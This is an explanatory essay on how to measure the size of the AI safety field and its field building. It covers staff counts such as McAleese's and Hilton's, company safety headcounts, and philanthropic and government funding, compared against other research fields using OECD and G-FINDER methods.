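# Measuring the size of AI safety field building against other fields

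## What field building is and what a size comparison contains

AI safety is the work of understanding and reducing the harm that artificial intelligence systems could cause. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts that harm into malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, which range from unreliability to a loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as upheaval in labour markets. Some of the work is technical, such as alignment research, which seeks methods that make advanced systems reliably act as people intend. Some of it concerns laws, standards and advice to lawmakers. The people doing this work are in AI companies, university laboratories, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

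The companies pay their own teams. Governments pay for their institutes and for some outside research. In February 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced £27 million for some 60 alignment projects, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Philanthropists provide much of the rest. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, spends mainly the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also names the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies as funders. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in *Anthropic Accused of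 Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026), describes Anthropic's leadership as roughly the sole funder of the field, but the Redwood grant alone is hard to reconcile with that claim.

### Field building and the work it should produce

Field building is the work of creating or enlarging a field, as distinct from the research or policy work that the field exists to do. *Building the field of AI safety*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes the aim as "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours lists fellowships such as MATS that pair newcomers with mentors, conferences, student groups, shared offices, courses, career advice, and the grantmaking that funds all of these.

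The methods of field building are old. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) found that funders of young research fields mostly tried the obvious things (workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres), while funders of advocacy paid for student clubs, local gatherings and popular media. These methods often worked.

Field building is sometimes easy to distinguish from the field's other work. Writing a course on how to test AI models is field building, and so is running a fellowship that places a lawyer in a senator's office. Testing a model is research, and the lawyer's help in drafting a bill is policy work.

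Many cases are less clear. A professor who spends most of the week on research still trains students, and 80,000 Hours points out that a single bill, California's SB-1047, probably gave many policymakers their first exposure to the subject. Some organisations also mix field building with other work. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, set up in 1971 with money from a family foundation, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years, by Muehlhauser's account. It ran classes and built a library, and its early staff also wrote some of the founding documents of bioethics. The size of a field-building estimate therefore depends on whether it counts the whole institute or only a share of its staff time.

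Counting a field and counting its field building therefore each require a boundary, a rule that decides which people, organisations, grants or papers belong. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Someone who used the report's topics as the boundary would find a smaller field in 2026 than in 2025, even if nobody had left it.

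Funders draw boundaries for their own purposes. Coefficient Giving has three major teams on AI risk, one of which is for what it calls capacity building. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by team member Asya, puts that team's 2025 grants at over $150 million. This is the closest thing to a funder's own figure for field building, but it is not specific to AI safety, because the team covers global catastrophic risk in general and only "mostly" AI.

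Field building is best kept separate from its product because a field can train many people and employ few of them. A trainee who goes on to work in the field full time is usually called a conversion. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, which has seven staff and runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now hold full-time AI safety roles, a conversion rate of roughly one in seven. Some of them would have joined the field anyway, and 80,000 Hours supposes, for the sake of argument, that the courses made each person about 10% more likely to join. On that assumption, the courses account for about 100 careers.

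### Units: people, time and money

Headcount is the number of people involved, however much time they give. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work for a year, so two people working half time make one FTE. If 60 people work full time in a field and 80 work half time, the headcount is 140 and the FTE total is 100. Both figures are correct, so a writer can make the field look larger or smaller by choosing between them.

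The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that writes the international rules for research statistics, calculates full-time equivalents (FTEs) by dividing the hours people actually spend on research by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works. Nobody can count for more than one FTE in a year, and national offices should leave out people who spend less than a tenth of their time on research, about 20 working days. The OECD also warns that headcounts can include a person twice if they work at two institutions. Few informal counts of AI safety staff follow rules this strict.

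Comparisons of money also need to distinguish flows from stocks. A flow is an amount per year, and a stock is a total accumulated or held at one date. TNW reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation together with Anthropic's founders and employees holds a stock of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. At an assumed payout of 10% a year, that would yield a flow of $37 billion, which would go to every cause these donors care about. The same article gives Coefficient Giving's total since 2014 as about $7 billion and its giving for 2026 as $2 billion, about half of it for global health. Comparing the $7 billion with another field's annual budget would be a mistake, because it spans a dozen years and many causes.

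A pledge is money promised, a grant is money awarded and expenditure is money spent, and these can fall in different years. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Charities also hope for gifts from the company's employees. None of this money is paying salaries yet, and many of the employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

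A size comparison also needs a numerator, the quantity being judged, and usually a denominator, which divides the numerator to make it comparable. For example, dividing national research spending by gross domestic product lets a statistician compare Denmark with the United States. Finally, the comparison needs a reference class, the set of other fields used as the standard.

### What official research statistics leave out

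For an older field, the most convenient figures usually come from official statistics on research and development (R&D). OECD members compile these under common rules, which the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* sets out. The manual defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. An activity must pass five tests, at least in principle:

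- it aims at new findings (novel);
- it rests on original concepts or hypotheses (creative);
- nobody can fix its outcome, cost or duration in advance (uncertain);
- someone has planned and budgeted it (systematic);
- others could use or reproduce the results (transferable and/or reproducible).

Most teaching does not meet the novelty test for R&D. The OECD excludes vocational training by name, though a new method of delivering training could qualify. Universities are harder to classify because the same staff teach and do research, so statisticians are supposed to divide staff time between the two. A doctoral student's own research counts, and so does supervision that amounts to directing a real research project. Coursework, lessons in research methods and the marking of theses do not count. The exclusion of teaching is long-standing. *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation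 by the US National Science Foundation, reproduces an earlier edition of the manual in which education and training head the list of activities to exclude.

R&D also excludes other activities relevant to field building, including policy advice, media relations, and raising, managing and distributing research grants. Scientific conferences are excluded too, unless they mainly support R&D. Research that gives decision makers a thorough knowledge of a social or natural phenomenon still counts as R&D.

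Under these rules, an introductory course on AI safety would not count as R&D, nor would a student group, a careers service, a grantmaker's salaries or a fellowship that places people in government offices. Research fellowships would count in part. A fellow's own project under a mentor resembles a doctoral student's and would probably count, but the seminars and social events around it would not. The research part may be sizeable, since 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two field-building organisations that about 2,000 research fellows will train in AI safety in 2026, compared with about 300 people in other fellowships. Official figures therefore omit most kinds of field building but include the research that apprentices do, and nobody has worked out what fraction of field-building spending they cover.

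Comparing everything funders spend on AI safety, including courses and conferences, with another field's official R&D makes AI safety look larger than it would on equal terms. Comparing only AI safety's field building with the other field's entire research budget makes it look tiny. A fair comparison either removes from the AI safety figure whatever official R&D excludes or adds the other field's training and conference costs, which researchers have to find in funders' records and in histories like Muehlhauser's.

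### Three meanings of "large"

People who work in AI safety often call their field tiny, while its critics often describe it as rich and well organised. They may disagree about the numbers, but they may also be answering different questions. A field can be large compared with other fields at the same stage, with the activity it tries to make safe, or with what the problem needs.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that a field of research on the safety of delivery drones has 100 full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff and $20 million a year.

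Drone safety is large if the reference class is four other safety fields, each measured ten years after its first dedicated institute opened. At that age, those fields had between 15 and 40 staff and between $2 million and $6 million a year in funding. Drone safety has two and a half times the staff of the biggest of them and more than three times the funding.

Drone manufacturers and operators employ 40,000 people and spend $8 billion a year. The safety share, meaning safety work as a fraction of the activity it belongs to, is 0.25% by both headcount and spending, so there is one safety researcher for every 400 people in the industry.

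The field is about the right size for the problem. Engineers have listed the tests and designs that would bring accidents down to an agreed level, and they estimate that the job takes 110 staff and $21 million a year for five years. The field has over 90% of that staff and money.

All of these verdicts rest on the same 100 people and $20 million, and each would change under a different assumption. If $6 million of the budget goes on courses and events, and the figures for the peer fields come from official R&D statistics, the comparable sum is $14 million. Drone safety still comes out ahead, but by a narrower margin. If safety staff are compared with the 2,000 engineers who design flight controls instead of the whole industry, their share rises from 0.25% to 5%. If the engineers have missed half of the problem, a field that seemed the right size is only half the size it needs to be.

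The comparisons also serve different purposes. Comparing a field with its peers shows whether it has grown unusually fast or slowly for its age, but the peers may all have been too small. The safety share tracks priorities and can fall while the field grows. 80,000 Hours, for instance, holds that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both funding and staff. Only the estimate of need addresses whether the amount is enough, and it is the hardest of the three to make for AI safety because the field has no agreed list like the drone engineers'.

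A field that is clearly too small for the need may still be unable to use more money right away. Its absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money, or the number of new people, it can take in before the results per added dollar or person fall sharply. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, that only a small fraction of them have what the employer wants, and that those few tend to get several offers. If the drone field were in that position, with perhaps ten people able to lead a new team, doubling its budget to $40 million would mostly raise those ten people's salaries.

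## Deciding who counts and counting staff

The drone example took its 100 staff as given. Nobody keeps a register of AI safety workers, so a writer who wants a figure for the real field has to work it out. That means writing a rule for who counts, listing the organisations that employ such people, estimating the FTEs at each, checking the total against a source compiled differently, and stating a range.

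### Writing the inclusion rule

*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (Benjamin Hilton, 2023) uses an unusually explicit rule for whom to count. It includes researchers, engineers and other staff who work directly on technical safety, strategy or governance to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It excludes people still training for such work, engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers happen to use, and people doing "indirect" work, such as research on other harms from AI that may turn out to help with existential risk. Complementary roles, mostly support staff, are counted separately.

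Hilton then estimated the number in three ways, each with a 90% confidence interval.

| Starting point | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| A model by Gavin Leech that includes some academics | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| Stephen McAleese's count for 2022 | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

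Hilton combined the three figures by taking their geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which gives a single high estimate less influence than an ordinary average would. The result was about 312 technical and 107 other FTEs. Hilton rounded the total to 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000. An ordinary average would have given about 460. For complementary roles, the central estimate was 770, but the interval of 2 to 2,357 is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative.

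The estimate of 400 took about two days, and an earlier estimate of 300 took three or four hours. Hilton thought more effort would not help much, because the remaining uncertainty came from poor data and judgement calls about what counts, and because the field is very small at either figure. That is reasonable for someone choosing a career but less reassuring for someone measuring growth, since the total rose by a third with no change in the field.

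David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the rule itself. Krueger argued that many people do work that is technically indistinguishable from the work of those "directly" reducing existential risk, and that leaving them out of the count sends newly worried researchers the message that they do not belong. The objection is partly about diplomacy, but it also raises a measurement problem, because Hilton's rule depends on a person's purpose, which is hard to determine from a staff page.

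A rule can instead depend on the job. In a 2026 study of the US workforce that builds AI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defined AI development jobs as roles that need specialised skills and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. It trained a classifier to find such roles in US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, then estimated the size of the workforce from a dataset of employee profiles. This approach includes AI engineers at banks and hospitals. Counts of AI safety staff have mostly started from a list of employers, so they miss people who do safety work at employers not on the list.

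### McAleese's count for 2025

The fullest such list is in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which puts the field at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in all. McAleese's count for 2022 was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Technical work here means research such as alignment, testing, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Non-technical work means policy, governance, advocacy and forecasting.

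McAleese searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then checked each one's website and team page, LinkedIn, its publications and who was associated with it. McAleese called the final number "an intuitive guess based on this information". The big AI companies have no page listing their safety staff, so McAleese used their research agendas and publications and tried to count the teams that work on safety full time.

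The text and the tables differ slightly. The technical table has 69 rows totalling 629 FTEs. The text also gives 629 FTEs, but for 70 organisations, and the table's footer still reads 70 and 645. The footer seems to be left over from an earlier version that listed Apart Research, a group that runs research hackathons, twice. Three of the organisations closed in 2024, and removing their 25 FTEs leaves 604. The non-technical table has 45 rows totalling 489 FTEs, while the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. The active organisations in the two tables therefore total 1,093 FTEs.

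These slips are small, and the effect of guessing is probably small too. If every technical row were a guess with a typical error of 50%, as likely to be high as low, the errors would largely cancel, and the typical error in the total would be about 54 FTEs, or 9%. But if McAleese's method systematically finds only two thirds of each team, the errors all run in the same direction and do not cancel. The true total would then be about 900, and guessing each row more carefully would not reveal the shortfall.

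The 2022 count had a low, middle and high figure for each organisation and a note on how confident McAleese was. At one stage, its figures for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge were 2, 5 and 15. The 2025 count has a single number per row, so readers cannot tell which numbers are reliable.

### Where the list is too low and too high

Company teams are the most obvious gap. McAleese's tables list 40 people at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind and 25 at OpenAI, with technical and governance staff combined. One reader of the post thought DeepMind's technical team alone had more than 40.

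A different method gives far larger numbers. For the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) asked the companies for their figures. They declined, so Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Anthropic had 119 of them, three times McAleese's figure.

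Part of the difference comes from who was counted. Glass.ai counted people who keep systems secure or stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as those who work on alignment. It also included staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, some of whom are unlikely to be full-time safety workers. Six months of hiring may explain some of the rest. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety work is part of all its key teams. None of the companies gave its own count, and all three have an interest in a high one.

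Anthropic's reply also raises the problem of counting people who work on safety part-time. Fifty engineers who each spend one day a week on safety add up to ten FTEs, but none of them is counted as a safety researcher. McAleese acknowledged that large numbers of such staff could raise the true total at the companies. The same problem arises with a university researcher who spends half the year on new alignment methods and half on ordinary language-model work.

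Some of the table's counts are clearly too low for other reasons. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated its technical staff at 18 FTEs, while the table lists 10. The researcher also said that McAleese had missed several Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety organisations.

Other rows are too high. The non-technical table lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but the centre also studies ethics and the humanities, and one of its staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of the total was relevant to advanced AI. The same person expected other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, to need a similar correction. McAleese replied that the number for each organisation was already a guess at how many of its staff focus on safety, and that some guesses may have been too high.

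### What academics add

A university researcher may do work that helps with AI safety without belonging to a safety organisation. In 2020 Gavin Leech argued that academics in neighbouring subjects are numerous enough to contribute at least on the same order as the dedicated community, meaning places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

The argument depends on overlaps. Research that makes AI systems more capable overlaps with research that makes today's systems safe. Robustness, the ability to cope with noisy or hostile inputs, is a goal of both. Research on the safety of today's systems overlaps in turn with the problem of controlling far more advanced ones, provided that those resemble what exists now. Leech wrote the relevant share of academic AI research as:

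relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. Leech multiplied the result by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he estimated at 84,000 to 103,000. He then cut it by 80% because he assumed that research aimed at something else is much less useful.

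SL appears in both terms, so the formula simplifies to SL × (C × CS + S). The answer is therefore proportional to SL, which nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented values, that C is 90%, CS is 5% and S is 3%, and that there are 90,000 academics. If SL is 10%, 675 academics are doing relevant work, and the 80% discount reduces them to the equivalent of 135 dedicated researchers. If SL is 1%, the equivalent is 14 dedicated researchers. If SL is 50%, it is 675, more than the total in McAleese's technical table.

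Leech made several choices that push the estimate down. The model leaves out industry, academics outside technical subjects, and the best-known academic safety centres, which already count as part of the dedicated community. It also omits universities' strengths, such as training students, supplying senior mentors and winning government money.

The main disagreement in the replies was about the discount. One critic argued that alignment needs sustained attention and that people working on other problems will rarely solve it by accident. The critic estimated that the dedicated community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implies a discount much steeper than 80%. Leech's own check seemed to support the criticism. In it, Leech listed nine notable academic contributions from two decades, along with two pieces of work that the dedicated community had produced in about a year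 and that Leech rated more highly. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind, and agreed that a measure of value would be better than a headcount if anyone had one.

A reader who was putting AI tools into hospital radiology clinics objected that Leech's estimate left out companies, which work hard on robustness because their products fail without it. But the same reader judged that over 90% of explainability research does nothing to show how models work internally. Counting every explainability paper would therefore add many people who contribute little.

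Almost every small field has a large neighbouring field. Universities employ thousands of people who study animals, but nobody concludes from this that animal welfare is well staffed. Counting people in neighbouring fields makes AI safety look bigger relative to another field only if its neighbours help it more than the other field's neighbours do. A fair comparison should therefore count them for both fields or for neither.

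Leech later said the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound, which seems about right. In Hilton's table, the method adapted from Leech produced a technical total of 580, more than twice the 267 from McAleese's list.

Counting authors gives a much larger figure again. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a search of conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, with a language model used to remove off-topic matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords. If the authors divide in the same way, about 9,200 people have written on safety alone. This is a headcount, so a student who helped with one paper counts as much as a full-time researcher. If each person spent a tenth of a working year on safety, the total would be 920 FTEs.

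### Growth rates and the problem of the past

McAleese reports that technical organisations grew by 24% a year and technical FTEs by 21%, based on exponential curves fitted to the years 2010 to 2025. Non-technical organisations and FTEs both grew by about 30% a year, but that figure comes from a straight-line fit. A straight line adds the same number every year, so its percentage growth falls over time and no single annual rate describes it.

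The larger problem is that McAleese knew only the present size of each organisation, and drew the curve by assuming that size had never changed. Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety staff in 2025, so the curve also counts 30 in 2010, the year it was founded. On this assumption the technical field had 56 FTEs in 2015, more than half of them at DeepMind. A reader who was around at the time guessed that no more than 30 people were doing such research, and McAleese agreed that 56 was too high.

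The assumption also means that no organisation adds staff after it opens. All the growth in the curve therefore comes from new organisations, which is probably why the growth rates for staff and organisations are so close.

The 2022 count had used a different assumption, that an organisation starts with about one person and grows in a straight line to its present size. With f for the founding year and s for the size in 2025, the size in year t is then:

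1 + (s − 1) × (t − f) / (2025 − f)

The two assumptions give very different totals for earlier years when applied to the technical table, although both give 604 for 2025. The table below compares these totals with McAleese's 2022 count.

| Basis for 2022 | Technical FTEs in 2022 | Annual growth to 604 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation always had its 2025 size | 386 | 16% |
| McAleese's count at the time | about 300 | 26% |
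| Every organisation grew in a straight line from one person | about 164 | 54% |

(The three organisations that closed in 2024 keep their listed size in the first and last rows.) The first and last rows are extremes, since organisations neither open at full size nor all start with a single employee. The middle row is the best of the three, but the 2022 count included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, scattered academics and trainees, and the 2025 tables have no such category. Without those 80, the 2022 figure falls to about 220 and growth rises to 40% a year. The longer list of organisations in 2025 has the opposite effect, overstating growth because some of the groups that McAleese added already existed in 2022.

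The same caution applies to McAleese's test of the old forecast. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 20% below the new count of 604. This gap doesn't show that the field grew faster than its trend, because the model was fitted to the listed organisations alone and its curve stood at about 200 in 2022, when the full count was 300. Starting from 300 and growing at the model's own rate of 28% a year would have given 629. The forecast was too low or slightly too high depending on which 2022 figure is used.

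Non-technical growth appears even faster, from about 100 to 489 FTEs in three years. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 account for 195 of those FTEs, led by the European AI Office with 50 and the UK's AI Security Institute with 25. This part is real growth if these bodies count as part of the field. The other 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, which would have had to roughly triple their combined staff to grow from 100. Some did hire, but the Leverhulme Centre went from about 5 people in the 2022 count to 25 in the 2025 count, and nobody suggests that it grew fivefold. CSET went from 10 to 20. One reader in 2022 already thought 10 was too high, because CSET does not focus on AI safety, and argued that the whole non-technical total should be about 55.

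The definition had also widened. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and excluded short-term problems such as bias. The 2025 tables include the AI Now Institute, a New York group that works mainly on the present-day power of AI companies. The fivefold increase therefore reflects new organisations, hiring, a longer list and a broader definition, and the published data are not enough to separate these effects cleanly.

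A reader of the 2025 post noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. The new series has more than 100 technical staff in 2016, where the old one had fewer than 50. The reader reasoned that if each new count finds people who had been working on the subject for years, the present count is probably too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese answered that the change of assumption explains some of the increase, as the table above confirms. The rest comes from finding more organisations, so the present count is probably still too low, but by less than the reader estimated.

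### Separating field builders from researchers

McAleese's technical table includes several organisations that mainly train or host researchers. MATS, a mentoring fellowship, has 20 FTEs. Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which provide office space and programmes, have 18 and 10. Apart Research has 30. PIBBSS, which runs a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, and a student team at Harvard have 5 each. Together these organisations have 88 FTEs, or 15% of the 604 active technical staff.

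The total of 88 FTEs only approximates the number of people doing field building. Apart's participants write papers, the Harvard students do their own research, and it is unclear whether the 20 at MATS are the people who run the programme, the fellows or a mixture. Counting only MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative gives 48 FTEs. Counting all six organisations and adding two others gives 110. The additions are the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has 15 FTEs under "research" in the non-technical table, and BlueDot Impact, whose seven staff appear in neither table.

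| Rule for field building | FTEs | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: three training and hosting bodies | 48 of 1,093 | 4% |
| The six training and hosting bodies in the technical table | 88 of 1,093 | 8% |
| Wide: the six, plus Open Philanthropy and BlueDot Impact | 110 of 1,100 | 10% |

Even the wide figure is probably low. Neither table includes 80,000 Hours, and both omit most student groups, conference organisers and smaller funders. Professors who train students appear only as researchers. McAleese set out to list organisations that do safety research and governance, and the tables include field builders only where they resemble research groups.

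About 2,000 research fellows are expected in 2026. If each worked full time on a project for three months, they would do 500 FTEs of work, about as much as all the technical researchers in McAleese's table, excluding field builders. Hilton's rule would leave the fellows out because they are still learning, while a rule that counts all research effort would nearly double the technical total. Either choice is defensible, but a comparison that includes fellows in AI safety should include doctoral students in the other field.

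### From a core count to a wide one

Two boundaries are useful for the rest of the comparison. The core boundary includes people whose main job is research or policy work on risks from advanced AI. The wide boundary adds field builders, company staff who work on any kind of safety, and researchers at organisations that do not describe themselves as part of the field.

Adjusting McAleese's tables gives a core total of roughly 960 FTEs. Removing the 88 field builders leaves 516 technical FTEs. On the non-technical side, removing Open Philanthropy's 15 and counting only a quarter of the staff at the Leverhulme Centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute leaves 444.

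For the wide boundary, replacing the 105 people McAleese placed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with Glass.ai's 373 raises the full count from 1,093 to about 1,360. This total mixes a 2025 list with a 2026 headcount, and it still leaves out people at universities beyond the groups McAleese listed. Adding Hilton's two support workers for each direct worker would count some support staff twice, because many of McAleese's figures come from team pages that already include them.

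Published statements from 2026 give higher figures but explain less about how they were reached. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026) calls 1,100 a likely undercount because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from highly capable AI. McAleese's tables do include the European AI Office and several general institutes, but the criticism holds for universities and most company staff. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number of people working on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. Todd bases this on knowing the organisations, and adds that 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates, which remain unpublished. Todd's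 agreement with 80,000 Hours is weak confirmation because the two are closely connected.

No full organisation-by-organisation count for 2026 has appeared. Glass.ai's is the only count from that year with a described method, and it covers four companies. The most defensible figures are about 1,000 FTEs on the core boundary in 2025, and between 1,400 and a few thousand on the wide one. Neither includes research done by AI systems. The core figure is best compared with a count of another field's dedicated researchers, and the wide figure with a count that also includes that field's company engineers, part-timers and trainers.

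## Counting the money

Funders publish more than employers do, so money is easier to trace than staff. It is also easier to count twice, because the same dollar can appear in a donor's annual letter, the accounts of a fund that passes it on, and an announcement by the group that spends it.

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund. The fund grants $8 million of it to a training organisation, which passes $1 million on to its graduates to start projects. The three announced grants add up to $19 million, but only $10 million is available to spend: $2 million at the fund, $7 million at the training organisation and $1 million among the graduates.

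Avoiding this takes four steps:

1. Fix one year, and put every amount into one currency at that year's prices.
2. Count each dollar where someone spends it on salaries, rent, stipends or computing, and nowhere else.
3. Record pledges, grants and expenditure separately, and never add one to another.
4. Divide the result into field building, research and advocacy, using staff time or budget lines for organisations that do more than one of these.

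AI safety has no annual survey that does this. Research on neglected diseases has had one since 2008.

### How G-FINDER counts a field's money

G-FINDER is a yearly survey of spending on new drugs, vaccines and other products for diseases such as malaria, leprosy and sleeping sickness. Policy Cures Research, a Sydney group, sent the first survey to 551 organisations in 43 countries. The group now publishes the results as Impact Global Health, and the survey goes to more than 900 organisations in about 60 countries.

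There was no agreed definition of a neglected disease, so the group first listed every disease that a major health body or publication had called neglected, and 17 experts then filtered the list. A disease qualifies if it disproportionately affects people in low- and middle-income countries, needs new products, and has a market too weak to attract companies.

The experts apply the filter to each product as well as each disease. Drugs for bacterial pneumonia do not qualify, because companies can already make money from them. Pneumonia vaccines qualify only if they suit infants under two and the strains common in poorer countries. If a vaccine also covers strains found in rich countries, only the costs specific to poorer countries count, according to Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023).

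In 2014 the experts decided that dengue vaccines had gained a commercial market, so the group removed them from the list and from the figures for all earlier years, which kept the series consistent. The definition of AI safety staff widened between 2022 and 2025, but the earlier counts have not been revised to match.

To avoid double counting, Policy Cures Research first asks each organisation which roles it plays. An organisation that receives money and passes it on reports the grants it received, the grants it made and its own research costs. If possible, it also adds an identifier linking the money it received to the money it passed on. Policy Cures Research can then follow a grant from one organisation to the next and count it once. A financial year from April 2023 to March 2024 counts as 2023 because most of it falls in that year.

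For some funders, including the US National Institutes of Health, the largest funder of tuberculosis research, Policy Cures Research (2023) relies on public records instead of survey answers. Drug companies do answer the survey, but the group publishes only combined totals for large and small firms, to protect confidentiality. A similar arrangement might suit the AI companies that would not give their safety headcounts.

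Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports total spending of $4.17 billion in 2023, $29 million less than in 2022. But slightly more organisations took part, and among a constant set of participants spending fell by $70 million. This adjustment separates changes in the field from changes in which organisations were counted, which McAleese's staff counts could not do.

G-FINDER also has limits as a model. It leaves out advocacy, community education and general capacity building, so its totals, like official R&D statistics, include very little field building. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest funders in the data, also pays for the survey.

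### What AI safety receives in a year

The best starting point for philanthropy is the largest funder's own account. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking, reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

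The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum, covers Coefficient and ten other funders. Its entries add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but the footnotes show that several are guesses. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, has not reported its spending, so the compiler entered $10 million, apparently a third of the $30 million it raised over three years. For Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, the compiler doubled the increase in Longview's published total over the first half of 2026.

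The bulletin puts Coefficient's 2025 grants at $400 million, based on the public grant lists of two of its funds. That is $49 million more than Coefficient's own figure. The difference may come from grants on other catastrophic risks, or from AI policy grants, which Coefficient's description of its portfolio does not mention. Using Coefficient's figure lowers the 2025 total to about $500 million. The total still counts some money twice because one funder sometimes gives through another, but the compiler thinks the effect is small.

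This is consistent with an independent estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that Western philanthropy for AI safety totals $250 million to $600 million a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy for climate change mitigation totaled $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023.

These figures are all funders' commitments, which far exceed spending when funding is growing fast. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together the three grants add about $298 million to the commitments for 2026. Assuming the Resolution grant also lasts three years, they will fund about $111 million of work a year. The field is therefore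 unlikely to spend close to $1.8 billion in 2026.

Spending on company teams can only be estimated from staff numbers. Glass.ai found 373 people at four companies. Assuming each costs $500,000 to $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the total would be between $190 million and $370 million a year. This estimate has all the problems of Glass.ai's count, and it leaves out spending on computing power.

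Companies also give some money to outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023, has over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. This is a total, not a yearly amount, and a careful count has to split it between the companies and the philanthropists.

The figures for government spending are the weakest. After subtracting OpenAI's contribution, at most £21.4 million of the UK's grants for alignment projects was public money. That was for a round of grants, not an annual budget, and it did not cover the AI Security Institute's own staff. The two largest government bodies among McAleese's non-technical organisations, the European AI Office and the UK institute, had 75 FTEs between them. Assuming $200,000 per FTE, they would cost another $15 million a year.

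A published budget for a government AI safety institute may overstate what the institute spends, because some of its posts may be empty. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told the news site Semafor that these institutes have struggled to keep staff (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

| Source of money | Annual amount | What the figure is based on |
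|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 2025 | about $500 million | Money committed, some of it for several years |
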